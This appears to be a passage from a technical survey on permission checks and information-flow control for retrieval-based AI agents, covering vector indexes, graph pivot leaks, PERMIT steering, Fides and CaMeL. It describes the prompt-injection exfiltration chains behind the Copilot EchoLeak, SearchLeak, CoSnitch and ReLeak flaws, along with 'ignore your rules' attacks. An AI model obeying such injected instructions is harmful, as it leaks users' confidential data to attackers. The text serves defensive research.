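The filter protects data only if programs can't skip it. Arceo and Narsing tested the agent on both the client (the program on the user's side) and the server. Neither version leaked anything when it used the filter. But someone who tampers with the client can make it call an unfiltered search, so they recommend enforcing the check on the server. Doing so added about three seconds to each answer in their tests, mostly because of how the server handled tool calls. The check itself took about 19 milliseconds.

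Business databases need finer checks than document stores. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes three checks: whether the user may access the customer or other entity in the question, whether they may use that area of the business's data, and which fields the system must hide. The first check has to come before the agent asks the user to clarify an ambiguous name. Otherwise, if someone asks about "the Martin account" and the agent offers three accounts, the list may disclose who the customers are.

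Moving the check into the database engine leaves less for application programmers to get wrong. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two designs holding 50,000 documents for 20 tenants. One kept embeddings and permissions in separate tables, and application code combined the results. The other kept everything in one table and applied the permissions in the same query as the search. In 1,000 simulated queries, the design with separate tables leaked in 0.2% and the single-table design in none.

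Budigi and Sirigiri built filter bugs into the simulation, so the 0.2% does not show how common such bugs are. The single table could still leak, though they call this impossible, because their sample query names the tenant and user in an ordinary condition that a programmer could omit. A rule attached to the table itself in the database would remove that risk. The single table also lets the database update a document and its embedding together. In the separate design, the two were out of sync for an average of 3.54 milliseconds after each change. For searches limited to one tenant and category, the single table cut the typical response time from 1.77 to 0.46 milliseconds.

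Permission filters can slow down large vector databases or make them miss results. These databases link each embedding to its near neighbours and follow the links toward the best match, which avoids comparing a question with every stored embedding. If one index covers everybody's documents, the search spends time on embeddings that the user is not allowed to read. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate the extra work with an inflation factor, which is the number of embeddings in the index divided by the number that the user's role can read, rounded up. For a role that can read a tenth of the index, the search needs about ten times as many candidates. If it examines fewer, restricted documents take up places among the candidates, and the search misses permitted documents that belong in the results.

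A separate index for every role avoids this but duplicates every document that several roles share. In a three-role example, Han and colleagues calculate that separate indexes need 1.5 times the storage of a single one. Their system, VEDA, first groups embeddings by the exact set of roles that may read them and arranges the groups in a lattice. It then copies some groups to speed up searches and merges others to save space, within a storage limit that the operator sets. Across three datasets, it answered queries 2.24 to 5.60 times as fast as one earlier method, SIEVE, and 8.69 to 42.61 times as fast as another, HoneyBee.

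Han and colleagues stress recall, the share of relevant, permitted documents that a search finds, because a doctor who misses a record may choose the wrong treatment. A shared index also makes revoking access harder, because removing one role's embeddings can break the links that searches follow and force the operator to rebuild the index.

### Filtering after the search

A system can instead fetch the closest passages and then discard the ones the user is not allowed to read. This does not satisfy Denning's condition. If the system fetches five passages and three are restricted, the user gets two, while a search of the authorised view would have returned five. The short list may also reveal that restricted documents on the subject exist.

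Arceo and Narsing measured how much this approach misses when the system fetches five times as many passages as it needs. They used recall among the top five results:

| Passages in the store | Recall after filtering |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

In Arceo and Narsing's test, no unauthorised passage got through, but at 50,000 passages the search was almost useless. An agent relying on it might tell users that a document doesn't exist when they are allowed to read it. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* reports no loss from the same approach, but its test fetched twenty items and included only eight distractors, so restricted items could never crowd out all the permitted ones. A large company's store is likely to be closer to Arceo and Narsing's.

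In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 118 studies of protection for retrieval systems and concluded that late checks are far riskier than early ones. They cite Namboothiri's finding that fetching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of ordinary queries. This seems to contradict Arceo and Narsing's result of zero, probably because the two results count exposure differently. By the time an application filters the results, restricted passages have already left the database and may be in its memory or logs, even if none reaches the model.

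### Checking the finished answer

A permission check after generation can keep restricted information from the user, but the search software and the model have already processed the restricted passages. The check also has to recognise that information in whatever words the model uses.

Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removes word sequences matching a protected source. It eliminated copying of passages of 20 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. But a model could still give the same facts in other words. An attacker who asked three questions in a row, adapting them to the replies, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model, Qwen3-8B.

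Using a model to judge permission has a related weakness. In one study that Liu and colleagues review, a model-based filter scored 0.89 on F1, which penalizes both wrongly blocked and wrongly admitted cases, while a simple fixed rule scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter for confidential company data caught only 74.35% of the relevant cases when users did not name the project they were asking about, whereas recorded permissions do not depend on how a user phrases a question.

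### When a graph search crosses a boundary

Some retrieval systems follow a vector search with a search of a knowledge graph, which links documents to the people, products and organisations they mention. The graph helps answer questions that draw on several documents. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) shows how the graph search can undo a working permission filter.

Suppose an engineer asks what a login service depends on. The vector search applies the tenant filter and returns documents from the engineer's own company. These documents mention a cloud supplier. The graph search then follows links from that supplier to every document that mentions it, without checking permissions. One of them is another customer's confidential incident report, which the system adds to the agent's context.

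Thornton measured this in three collections: invented documents for four tenants, 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and annual reports from 20 companies. He treated Enron's departments and the companies' industries as tenants. The main measure, retrieval pivot risk, is the share of queries for which at least one unauthorised item enters the context. Leakage@k counts such items per query.

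| Collection | Leaking queries, vector search only | Leaking queries, with graph search | Unauthorised items per query, with graph search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | 0 of 350 | 334 of 350 | 16.0 |
| Enron emails | 0 of 200 | 139 of 200 | 7.1 |
| Annual reports | 0 of 200 | 17 of 200 | 0.4 |

Thornton also calculates an amplification factor, the leakage with graph search divided by the leakage without it. Vector search leaked nothing, which makes the factor infinite, so he prefers the difference in leaked items. A fourth measure, pivot depth, counts the links between the starting passage and the first unauthorised item. It was two in every case, because the path runs from a permitted passage to a shared name, then to somebody else's passage. Limiting the search to one link stopped the leaks, but it also stopped the graph from connecting documents.

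The leaks in the table happened without an attacker. Some came from real links between departments and others from accidental ones, because the software that extracts names also treated dates and sums of money as shared entities. When Thornton removed the deliberately shared names from the invented collection, 93% of a set of adversarial queries still leaked. A better embedding model raised the leak rate for ordinary queries from 95.4% to 99.4%, because it found more relevant passages and those passages mentioned more entities.

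His remedy is to check permissions again on every item the graph search reaches. The check admits an item v for user u only if

tenant(v) = tenant(u) and sensitivity(v) ≤ clearance(u).

The permission check Thornton tested let the graph search finish, then filtered the results before they reached the model. It stopped every measured leak in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. It also blocked four attacks in which a user plants documents designed to connect to sensitive material.

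The check reduced the number of permitted items per query from 94 to 56, although vector search alone returned only 10. The nodes for people and suppliers belonged to no tenant, so the check rejected all of them, including those in the user's own documents. Thornton accepts the criticism that this amounts to turning off searches through shared names. He suggests labelling each name with all the tenants that mention it and checking permissions on the passages instead, but has not tested this. He counted permitted items rather than judging the quality of the answers.

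### What wrong labels do to the check

Thornton tested the check against labeling mistakes by randomly changing the sensitivity labels on up to 5% of the items, and found no leaks. The result is weaker than it sounds because the check also compares tenants, and he left the tenant labels unchanged. The check therefore still blocked other companies' documents, whatever their sensitivity. It would let through a confidential document from the user's own company if the document were mislabeled as public.

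Thornton also gave forged tenant labels to some of the attacker's planted documents, at rates of up to 10%, and again found no leaks. But he didn't change the labels on the victim's documents, and an attacker who could do that would defeat the check. He accepts that forged labels can bypass it and recommends that the system assign labels itself instead of letting uploaders choose them.

In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks*, Thornton found that nothing leaked when 5% of labels were randomly wrong, the highest random rate he tried. Liu and colleagues cite his work as evidence that defences for graph searches remain vulnerable at random error rates of 5% to 10%, which it does not show. Their caution is still sound for errors in tenant labels, which his random test did not cover.

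### Permissions that were too broad or out of date

A permission check can also work as designed and still give people information that nobody meant them to have. This is the main issue in the debate over Microsoft 365 Copilot. John reports that Microsoft itself calls oversharing one of the most common risks for companies introducing Copilot and publishes a plan for cleaning up permissions. Microsoft and its critics therefore largely agree on the facts, but they differ on how reassuring it is that Copilot shows users only what they can already open.

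That rule would be enough if every access list reflected a decision someone had made and still stood by. When a list is too broad, F, in Denning's terms, removes too little. The authorised view then contains the restructuring file, and a search that matches the view perfectly will return it. Moving the check does not help, so someone has to correct the lists or keep the files out of the index.

Bargury told John that, unlike curious people, agents do not tire of searching, and that they will find excessive permissions the way they find software flaws. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) points out that even when an access control system is formally verified, people still have to set the permissions, and they often set them wrongly or too broadly.

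Permissions that were right at first can also become wrong later, even without an attacker. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes how systems drift as teams change members and people update agents without reviewing their access. This can happen even within one conversation. Arceo and Narsing note that an agent may keep passages from earlier turns without checking permissions again, so a user who loses access at noon can still ask about a file the agent fetched at eleven. They propose checking authorisation at every turn.

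Delays in revoking access are more serious when an agent works quickly. Many systems give a program a token, a digital pass that works until it expires. If an agent makes v calls per second and the token lasts T seconds, it can make up to v × T calls after someone withdraws its access. At ten calls a second, a five-minute token allows up to 3,000 such calls. Tallam cites a proof by Parakhin that this kind of expiry fails at the speed of agents, and a proposal to limit the number of calls instead. If the system rechecks the agent's access after every n calls, the agent can make at most n unauthorised calls, however fast it works. Parakhin found that limiting calls this way reduced unauthorised operations 120-fold.

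### Service accounts and the confused deputy

Software often logs in with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Suppose a payroll agent has an account that can open every salary file, and an engineer asks it what a colleague earns. The file store confirms that the agent's account may open the file and returns the salary, but nothing checks whether the engineer is allowed to see it. Arceo and Narsing list this among the main ways that agents disclose data through their tools.

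Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *ConfusedPilot* defines it as a less privileged party getting a more privileged one to act on its behalf in a way that breaks confidentiality or integrity. The deputy here is the agent. Even with no flaw in its code, it can use the authority its owner gave it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Prompt injection can exploit the same weakness.

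The decision to use a service account can be easy to overlook. According to Microsoft figures that John cites, more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with low-code or no-code tools. The person who builds such an agent also decides whose permissions apply to each request, perhaps without realising it.

The usual remedy is an on-behalf-of protocol, in which the agent passes the user's identity to the file store, which checks the user's rights. The engineer's request for the salary then fails. But Karthikeyan and colleagues point out that these protocols, like other permission checks, apply only when the agent gets the data and do not control what it does afterwards.

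Delegation makes it harder to say whose rights should count. In Tallam's example, a main agent divides a question among three others: two fetch data from separate collections, and the third combines the results for the user. If the agents use their own accounts, the user may receive data that the user isn't allowed to open. If each agent inherits all the user's rights, an agent that needs one folder can open everything the user can. Passing on the user's identity therefore isn't enough to determine how much access each part of the task needs.

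Tallam describes a design by Prakash that attaches a chain of passes to the request. Each agent can give the next agent only rights that it has itself. The system can check a pass in 0.049 milliseconds, and in a test it rejected all 600 attempted attacks. The design controls what each agent can access, but it does not determine whether the user may see what the agents produce by combining permitted results.

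Even with the right access, agents in a chain may handle data they don't need to read. In an example from Karthikeyan and colleagues, a credit score passes through three other agents before reaching the one that requested it. AgentCrypt encrypts such data so that only the intended recipient can read it. In another example, a human resources agent tells an assistant agent to send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice, but confuses Aron with Aaron. The system has encrypted Aaron's salary for his own manager, so Alice receives a record she cannot open. In tests on 914 scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly at least 84% of the time, and the encryption protected the private data in every scenario, even when an agent made a mistake.

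## When the model decides what to release

A permission check works on whole documents or passages, but a reader may be entitled to only part of one. A hospital accountant, for example, needs the charges in a patient's record but has no right to the diagnosis. If the record is free text, it has no separate diagnosis field for software to hide. When an agent retrieves the record for the accountant, what the accountant learns depends on what the model writes.

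The same problem arises when a user asks an agent to write something for people who may read less than the user.

### Three conditions for a reference monitor

Security engineers call the component that enforces an access policy a reference monitor. James Anderson set out three conditions for one in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. The system must invoke the monitor every time a program accesses data, the monitor must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they can't be sure it meets the first two conditions.

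A permission filter inside a database can nearly meet the requirements for a reference monitor. Every search goes through the filter, users cannot alter it, and its rule may be a single line, but the database around it is too large to verify.

A language model that decides what to release falls short on all three conditions. It fails the first, even though every answer comes from the model, because a reference monitor decides before each access, and a model deciding whether to mention a diagnosis has already read it. The model also has no separate step for permitting or refusing. It writes its answer one token at a time, and nothing forces it to apply the rule to every sentence.

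A model is also easier to tamper with than an ordinary monitor, which keeps its policy where the programs it controls cannot write. The model receives its rules, the user's request and the retrieved passages together as text, so anyone who can add text to the context can try to change how the model applies the rules. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, which makes tampering harder but does not rule it out.

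Even a small model like Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can work out from them what information the model will release. Developers have to test the model on examples, which lets them estimate how often it leaks but not prove that it never will.

There is still a case for having the model do some of the filtering. A model will often recognise that a sentence about insulin reveals diabetes, whereas a simple filter that deletes the word "diabetes" from a record will miss it. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make models respect permission levels as an addition to ordinary access control, not a replacement.

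### Rules in the prompt and training on roles

The easiest way to make a model withhold information is to put the rules in its prompt, for instance that the user is an accountant and may see only charges. Sun and colleagues tested this on MedicalSys, a collection of about 16,000 hospital documents for four roles (medical staff, accountants, logistics administrators and human resources managers). They gave each role four permission levels, with about 3,000 questions and answers per level. Their leakage rate is the share of test cases in which the answer discloses something above the user's level.

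The researchers tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. With no rules in the prompt, both leaked in about 97% of cases. Nothing told the models who was asking, so they weren't disobeying anyone, but the figure shows how much there was to leak. Adding rules cut the rate to 9.0% for Llama and 42.2% for Qwen. Qwen also withheld much that users had a right to know. Its F1 score, which here measures how accurately the answers reported the facts a user was allowed to see, fell from 0.773 to 0.538.

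Developers can also train a model to respect roles. According to Sun and colleagues, the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests works for a single boundary between safe and unsafe, but poorly for many roles that each have several levels. Other developers train the model on an organisation's own policy, or train a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each department's data. Software can then load only the adapters that a user's role allows.

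Knowledge in an unloaded adapter cannot enter an answer, but the number of adapters grows with the number of roles and levels. Adapters also control only what the model learned in training. An agent that retrieves a restricted document puts its contents in the context, whichever adapters are loaded. Sun and colleagues did not compare a role-trained model, so their results don't show whether one would leak less than a model given rules in the prompt.

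### Changing the model's internal state

PERMIT, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, acts on the model while it runs. Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Sun and colleagues gave a model the same question and document with and without a statement of the user's permission level, then compared the two hidden states:

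Δh = h(with permission level) − h(without it).

Similar permissions shifted the hidden state in similar directions. Most of the variation also lay in few directions. For Qwen, 13 of the 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of it, and 162 accounted for 95%.

PERMIT therefore changes only a small part of the hidden state. A matrix R picks out the relevant directions and turns the hidden state h into a much shorter list, z = Rh. The software then replaces h with

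h + α Rᵀ(Wₖz + bₖ − z).

Wₖ and bₖ are numbers that Sun and colleagues trained for permission level k, Rᵀ converts the change back to the full hidden state, and α sets its strength. A second version of PERMIT multiplies each number in z by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of shifting it. The model's own weights do not change. The additions to Llama total fewer than 150,000 numbers, or 0.0018% of its size.

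For comparison, Sun and colleagues also tested ControlNet, an earlier method that changes a model's internal state to steer it toward refusals or safe answers.

| Method | Llama, leakage | Llama, F1 | Qwen, leakage | Qwen, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| PERMIT, shifting | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |
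| PERMIT, scaling | 0.1% | 0.819 | 11.0% | 0.711 |

ControlNet leaked little on Llama, partly because it suppressed facts that users were allowed to see. The shifting version of PERMIT leaked less and kept most of those facts. But restricted information still got through when the strength of the shift, α, was low, and permitted information also disappeared when α was well above 0.5.

Sun and colleagues then attacked the Llama versions by telling the model to ignore its rules or by claiming a higher rank for the user. Leakage was 14.0% with rules in the prompt, 7.8% with ControlNet and 1.0% with the shifting version of PERMIT.

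PERMIT comes closer to Anderson's conditions than a prompt does. The software applies it whatever the text contains and takes the permission level from outside the conversation. But it only changes the tendencies of a model that nobody can verify. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and warn that attackers who adapt to the method may get around it. Both models also date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for the much stronger models companies now use.

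Even a low rate can be a problem if someone keeps trying. If each attempt leaked independently with probability p, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of causing a leak, ten attempts would give a 61% chance of at least one. At 1%, a hundred attempts would give a 63% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and repeating a question that the model handles safely may never produce a leak. But an attacker can reword the question each time to look for a version that works.

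### Leaks without an attacker

Models also disclose restricted information when nobody is trying to get it. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) lists some of the academic benchmarks that measure this, including CI-Work, which scores whether a workplace agent passes on what a recipient needs and withholds the rest. The paper itself measures a more specific failure, in which a model removes something at the user's request and then reveals it by describing the edit. It calls that description a revision trace. In one example, a user asks for a password to be removed from a file before the file is shared. The model deletes the password, then adds a comment that says it was removed and quotes it.

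Zhang and colleagues first looked for revision traces in three public collections of conversations with AI assistants. They found 26,753 requests to revise something, and 2,363 of the replies, or 8.8%, contained a trace. In the largest collection, 36.8% of replies contained a trace when users withdrew something altogether, against 5.4% when they replaced one item with another. Some traces became public, as when one developer pasted a whole conversation, including the model's account of what it had removed, into the public history of a software project.

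Many such statements are harmless, and the conversations do not show which items were confidential. To measure whether replies reveal confidential items, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 tasks, such as writing a message to a colleague or a summary for outside readers. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, did each task both in a conversation and as an agent working with files. An automated reader then saw only the finished reply and tried to work out what the user had withdrawn.

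After a withdrawal, 56.9% of the replies in conversations and 50.3% of the agents' replies mentioned the edit. The reader recovered the withdrawn item from 13.7% and 13.4% of them, respectively. Most of the traces were in remarks before or after the text. A person who copies only the text would leave these out, but an agent that sends its reply straight to the recipient would include them.

The traces caused most of these disclosures. In one set of 1,239 replies, the reader recovered the item from 303. That number fell to 24 when Zhang and colleagues deleted the sentences about the edit, but only to 293 when they deleted unrelated sentences of similar length. The reader also recovered the item more often when the user had asked for it and then changed their mind (14.7% of replies) than when the user had never asked for it and told the model at the end to leave it out (5.9%).

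Leakage also varied with the type of information. The reader recovered 18.7% of the personal information but none of the passwords or other login credentials, although models mentioned removing credentials in about half of the replies. This is weak evidence that passwords are safe, because only six of the 200 items were credentials and the example of the quoted password came from a real conversation.

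Instructions reduced leaks but did not eliminate them. In tests on four of the models, telling the model that its whole reply would go to the recipient reduced the share of replies with a trace from 59.8% to 36.4%. Telling it to return only the finished text, with no notes or explanation, reduced that share from 59.7% to 27.5% and the reader's recovery rate from 15.3% to 4.7%.

Software outside the model did better. A filter that deleted sentences about edits cut recovery from 13.7% to 1.3% in conversations and from 13.4% to 3.1% for agents. The filter relied on the benchmark's list of names for each withdrawn item, and a real system would need another source for those names. In another test, the model had to put the text for the recipient in a separate field, and the software delivered only that field. Recovery fell to 0.1%, but 17.8% of requests produced no valid reply, mostly because of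 DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The separate field takes part of the release decision away from the model because software determines which text leaves, but the model still chooses what to write in that field.

### Instructions from someone without authority

A model that mentions a withdrawn item is trying to help its user, but under prompt injection it follows someone else's instructions. This is the modern form of the Trojan horse in Sandhu's example, except that the attacker can use a few sentences in an email or document instead of a program. The user is authorised to read the data and the agent reads it with the user's permissions, so only the injected instruction is unauthorised.

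The Bell-LaPadula rule against writing down would stop this theft, because an agent that had read an internal file could no longer send anything to an outside server. But the agent also couldn't email customers after reading the file, and few companies would accept that restriction in an office assistant.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this type of attack an "LLM scope violation" (LLM is short for large language model). He defines it as an attack in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. He compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it, which makes the model another confused deputy.

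Ravia argues that an email from outside an organisation should not be able to refer to the organisation's internal data. This is too strict as a general rule, because outside emails often refer to internal data for good reason. For example, a customer who asks about an order wants the employee, or the employee's agent, to look it up. The system needs to know whether the employee wants that action, and it cannot determine this from the email. Some designers therefore keep untrusted text away from the part of an agent that plans its actions.

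### Copilot from EchoLeak to ReLeak

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security companies disclosed a series of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants that let attackers take data their victims had permission to read.

The first was EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Aim co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that he and his colleagues had spent about three months reverse engineering Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack began with an email from outside the organisation that contained instructions for the model. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click anything. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal material, and the instructions could make the model send confidential data to the attacker.

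Only employees can use an organisation's Copilot, but the email let an outsider influence it without logging in. *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, describes the theft as remote and unauthenticated. According to Ravia, an attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and the files it had fetched.

The attack got past several defences Microsoft already had: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction that let the browser load images only from approved sites. Ravia thinks such emails are inherently hard to detect, because instructions meant for a model can look like ordinary instructions to the person who receives them. He also believes no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack.

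Microsoft patched EchoLeak, and Ravia reports that the company confirmed no customers had been affected. The attack could keep Copilot from citing the malicious email, so victims would have had little chance of noticing it. Microsoft therefore probably based its confirmation on its own records.

On 15 June 2026 another security company, Varonis, disclosed SearchLeak, which affected the search feature in the business version of Copilot. This time the victim had to click once on a link the attacker had prepared. As Taler reports in *SearchLeak* (2026), the attacker could then steal emails, meeting details and the one-time codes used to log in. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that files in OneDrive and SharePoint could also be stolen. The attacker had no access to the organisation, but once the employee clicked, the link exploited the access that Copilot had on the employee's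 behalf.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, although its severity score was only 6.5 out of 10 because, according to The Next Web, the attack requires a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in early June, before Varonis disclosed it. Taler had already found a similar one-click attack, Reprompt, on the personal version of Copilot. Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. The business version has additional safeguards, but they did not stop SearchLeak.

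Varonis also made the next disclosure, CoSnitch, in August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a chain of flaws that combined malicious links with memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in what an assistant stores between conversations. The planted text can affect later conversations, even after the user closes the chat. Microsoft patched CoSnitch on its servers. In its advisory, Microsoft classifies the flaw as information disclosure and says customers do not need to do anything.

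Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. He works at Cato AI Labs, the successor to the team that found EchoLeak, since Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. All three attacks again began with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved when the victim asked an ordinary work question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data got out in each case:

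- Copilot put confidential data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's Bing service passed the data on when it fetched the image.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link with confidential data in it, and the data left the organisation when Microsoft's background software processed the file.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly, although it runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network access.

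In the first two cases, ordinary Microsoft services sent the data out after the model had finished writing. A monitor that checked only the visible answer could have missed both leaks.

Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code flaw, which it rated critical with a severity score of 8.6, on 17 September. It fixed the document flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November, so the image flaw remained unfixed for at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Customers did not need to install anything. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Cato knows of no real attackers who have used the flaws.

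According to Cato, all three ReLeak attacks worked because Copilot could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and Microsoft's protections against prompt injection blocked none of them. Images had also been a way to get data out in EchoLeak, a year and a half earlier. Writing files and running code gave attackers further ways to do so. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products and so has an interest in saying this, but Microsoft's fixes confirm that the flaws were real.

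## Carrying labels through the language model

Software outside the model can decide whether to release an answer by comparing the answer's label with the readers' permissions. This comparison is simple, but determining the label is hard because nobody can tell exactly which inputs a language model used to produce an answer.

### One restricted passage restricts the whole answer

In an ordinary program, each statement names its inputs. After `c := a + b`, the label of `c` depends only on `a` and `b`. A language model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, so a word anywhere in the context can change any word of the answer. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) adds that programmers define what each operation in a program does, while a model's behaviour is only a by-product of its training. A program analyser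 can have a fixed rule for each operation, but nobody has such a rule for a model. The only label that is certainly safe for the output is the join of all the labels in the context.

Suppose a manager at Acme, the fictional firm from Ashby and colleagues, has a HIGH clearance and asks an agent to write an update on the heat-shield project for all staff. The agent retrieves the project record and the client list, which are LOW, and the row of the link table that names the project's sponsor, which is HIGH. The update's label is

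LOW ⊕ LOW ⊕ HIGH = HIGH.

The system cannot send the model's output to LOW staff, even if the only information in it is that the tests finished on time. Confirming that the sponsor's name is absent would not justify a lower label, because the output might mention a deadline that matters to only one client.

Lists of readers have the same effect. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya that previews the quarterly sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. The agent then cannot reply to Marco without Alex's approval, even to thank him.

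The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general outcome label explosion. It is a faster form of label creep, because a single search can retrieve a passage that restricts the rest of the conversation. Most published designs therefore try to keep restricted text out of the main model's context.

### Fides

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, an agent designed by Microsoft researchers in which every piece of data has a confidentiality label and an integrity label. The integrity label records whether the system can trust the data's source. For example, the system trusts the user's request but not an email from a stranger. Anything the model writes after reading both is untrusted, because an instruction hidden in the email may have influenced it.

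The agent works in a loop:

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions enter the context as trusted and public.
2. When a tool result enters the context, the software raises the context's label to the join of the old label and the result's label.
3. Whatever the model writes next, including a request to call a tool, gets the context's label.
4. Before running a tool call, a policy engine outside the model checks the labels on the call and on its arguments, which are the values the call passes to the tool.
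5. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool may have read.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first lets the agent take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision came from a trusted context. The second lets the agent send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. The second policy cannot stop injected instructions from hijacking the agent, but it limits what a hijacked agent can leak.

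With these rules alone, reading one outside email would make the context untrusted and block most later actions. So when a tool result's label is more restrictive than the context's, Fides stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To forward three emails to a colleague, for example, the model passes the name to the messaging tool, and Fides fills in the text when it runs the call.

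To summarize the emails, a model has to read them. Fides uses a second, quarantined model that cannot call tools, and stores its answer in another variable. A malicious email can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it cannot determine the agent's next action.

Sometimes the main model, called the planner, needs to know what a variable contains. If a user wants a calendar entry whenever an email asks for a meeting, the planner has to check each email for such a request. It can open the variable, which raises the context's label, or have the quarantined model answer only yes or no. Fides adds the type of answer to the label and ranks the types by how much information they can carry, from yes or no up to free text. A policy may then accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because one bit is too little to contain an instruction.

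### What Fides proves

The confidentiality theorem for Fides concerns explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of the agent's tool calls on stored data in one run, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their HIGH parts. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on all LOW data.

In other words, if someone replayed the same calls with different HIGH data, nothing LOW would change.

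This is weaker than noninterference because it holds the sequence of calls fixed, although HIGH data can affect which calls the agent makes. Suppose an agent reads a HIGH contract file and forwards a LOW document, stored in a variable, only if the contract is in trouble. The document passes the check on recipients, but the recipient learns something about the contract by receiving it. Costa and colleagues accept such implicit flows because noninterference would in practice prevent the agent from writing any LOW data after a call that might have read HIGH data. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out signals such as timing.

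*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee for agents written in its own small programming language. The guarantee is a form of noninterference that covers the probabilities of different outputs, but not what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. The system labels each result according to both the data and the decisions that led to it, as in Denning's rule for implicit flows. The paper argues that ignoring those decisions protects least where data and control are interchangeable, because a program can then leak information efficiently through its choices. This applies to agents, since the text a model reads may determine what it does next.

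Fides treats the user's request, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, and the models as trusted, and it depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely.

The guarantee can also depend on how the planner interprets the user's request. Kolluri and colleagues, who built on Fides, let a tool send data out if the call comes from a trusted context or the recipient is on the data's list of readers. A call from a trusted context may therefore send confidential data to someone who is not on the list. Security researchers call this robust declassification, because an outsider cannot trigger the release. The assumption is that the user wanted the release, but the planner has to infer this from the request, and Costa and colleagues note that models misinterpret requests.

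Acme's link table would probably count as trusted because it is the company's own data. Under the either-or rule, an agent that misunderstood the manager could therefore send the sponsor's name to every LOW employee without breaking the policy. Microsoft's sample policy for posting in its Teams chat software similarly allows any message from a trusted context, and compares the permitted readers with the channel's members only when the context is untrusted. Requiring both conditions would block such leaks, but it would also block more legitimate work.

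### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also published in 2025, attaches labels to individual values instead of a whole context. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the task in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When a step requires reading text, the program passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value.

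In CaMeL, each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, called capabilities. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the arguments and their capabilities and returns allow or deny.

The plan is complete before any model reads a document, so an instruction in a document can change the value of a variable but cannot add a step. This also limits how far a restricted passage spreads. If Acme's agent fetches the project record in one step and the link table in another, only values computed from the link table carry its restriction. The join still applies to everything the quarantined model reads at once, but the rest of the program works like the ordinary code Denning had in mind.

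Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL's fixed plan cannot adapt to tool results the way Fides can. Fides can open a variable and change course, but its context then becomes more restrictive. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, add that CaMeL's guarantees depend on someone writing every tool's policy correctly, because no uniform rule covers all flows.

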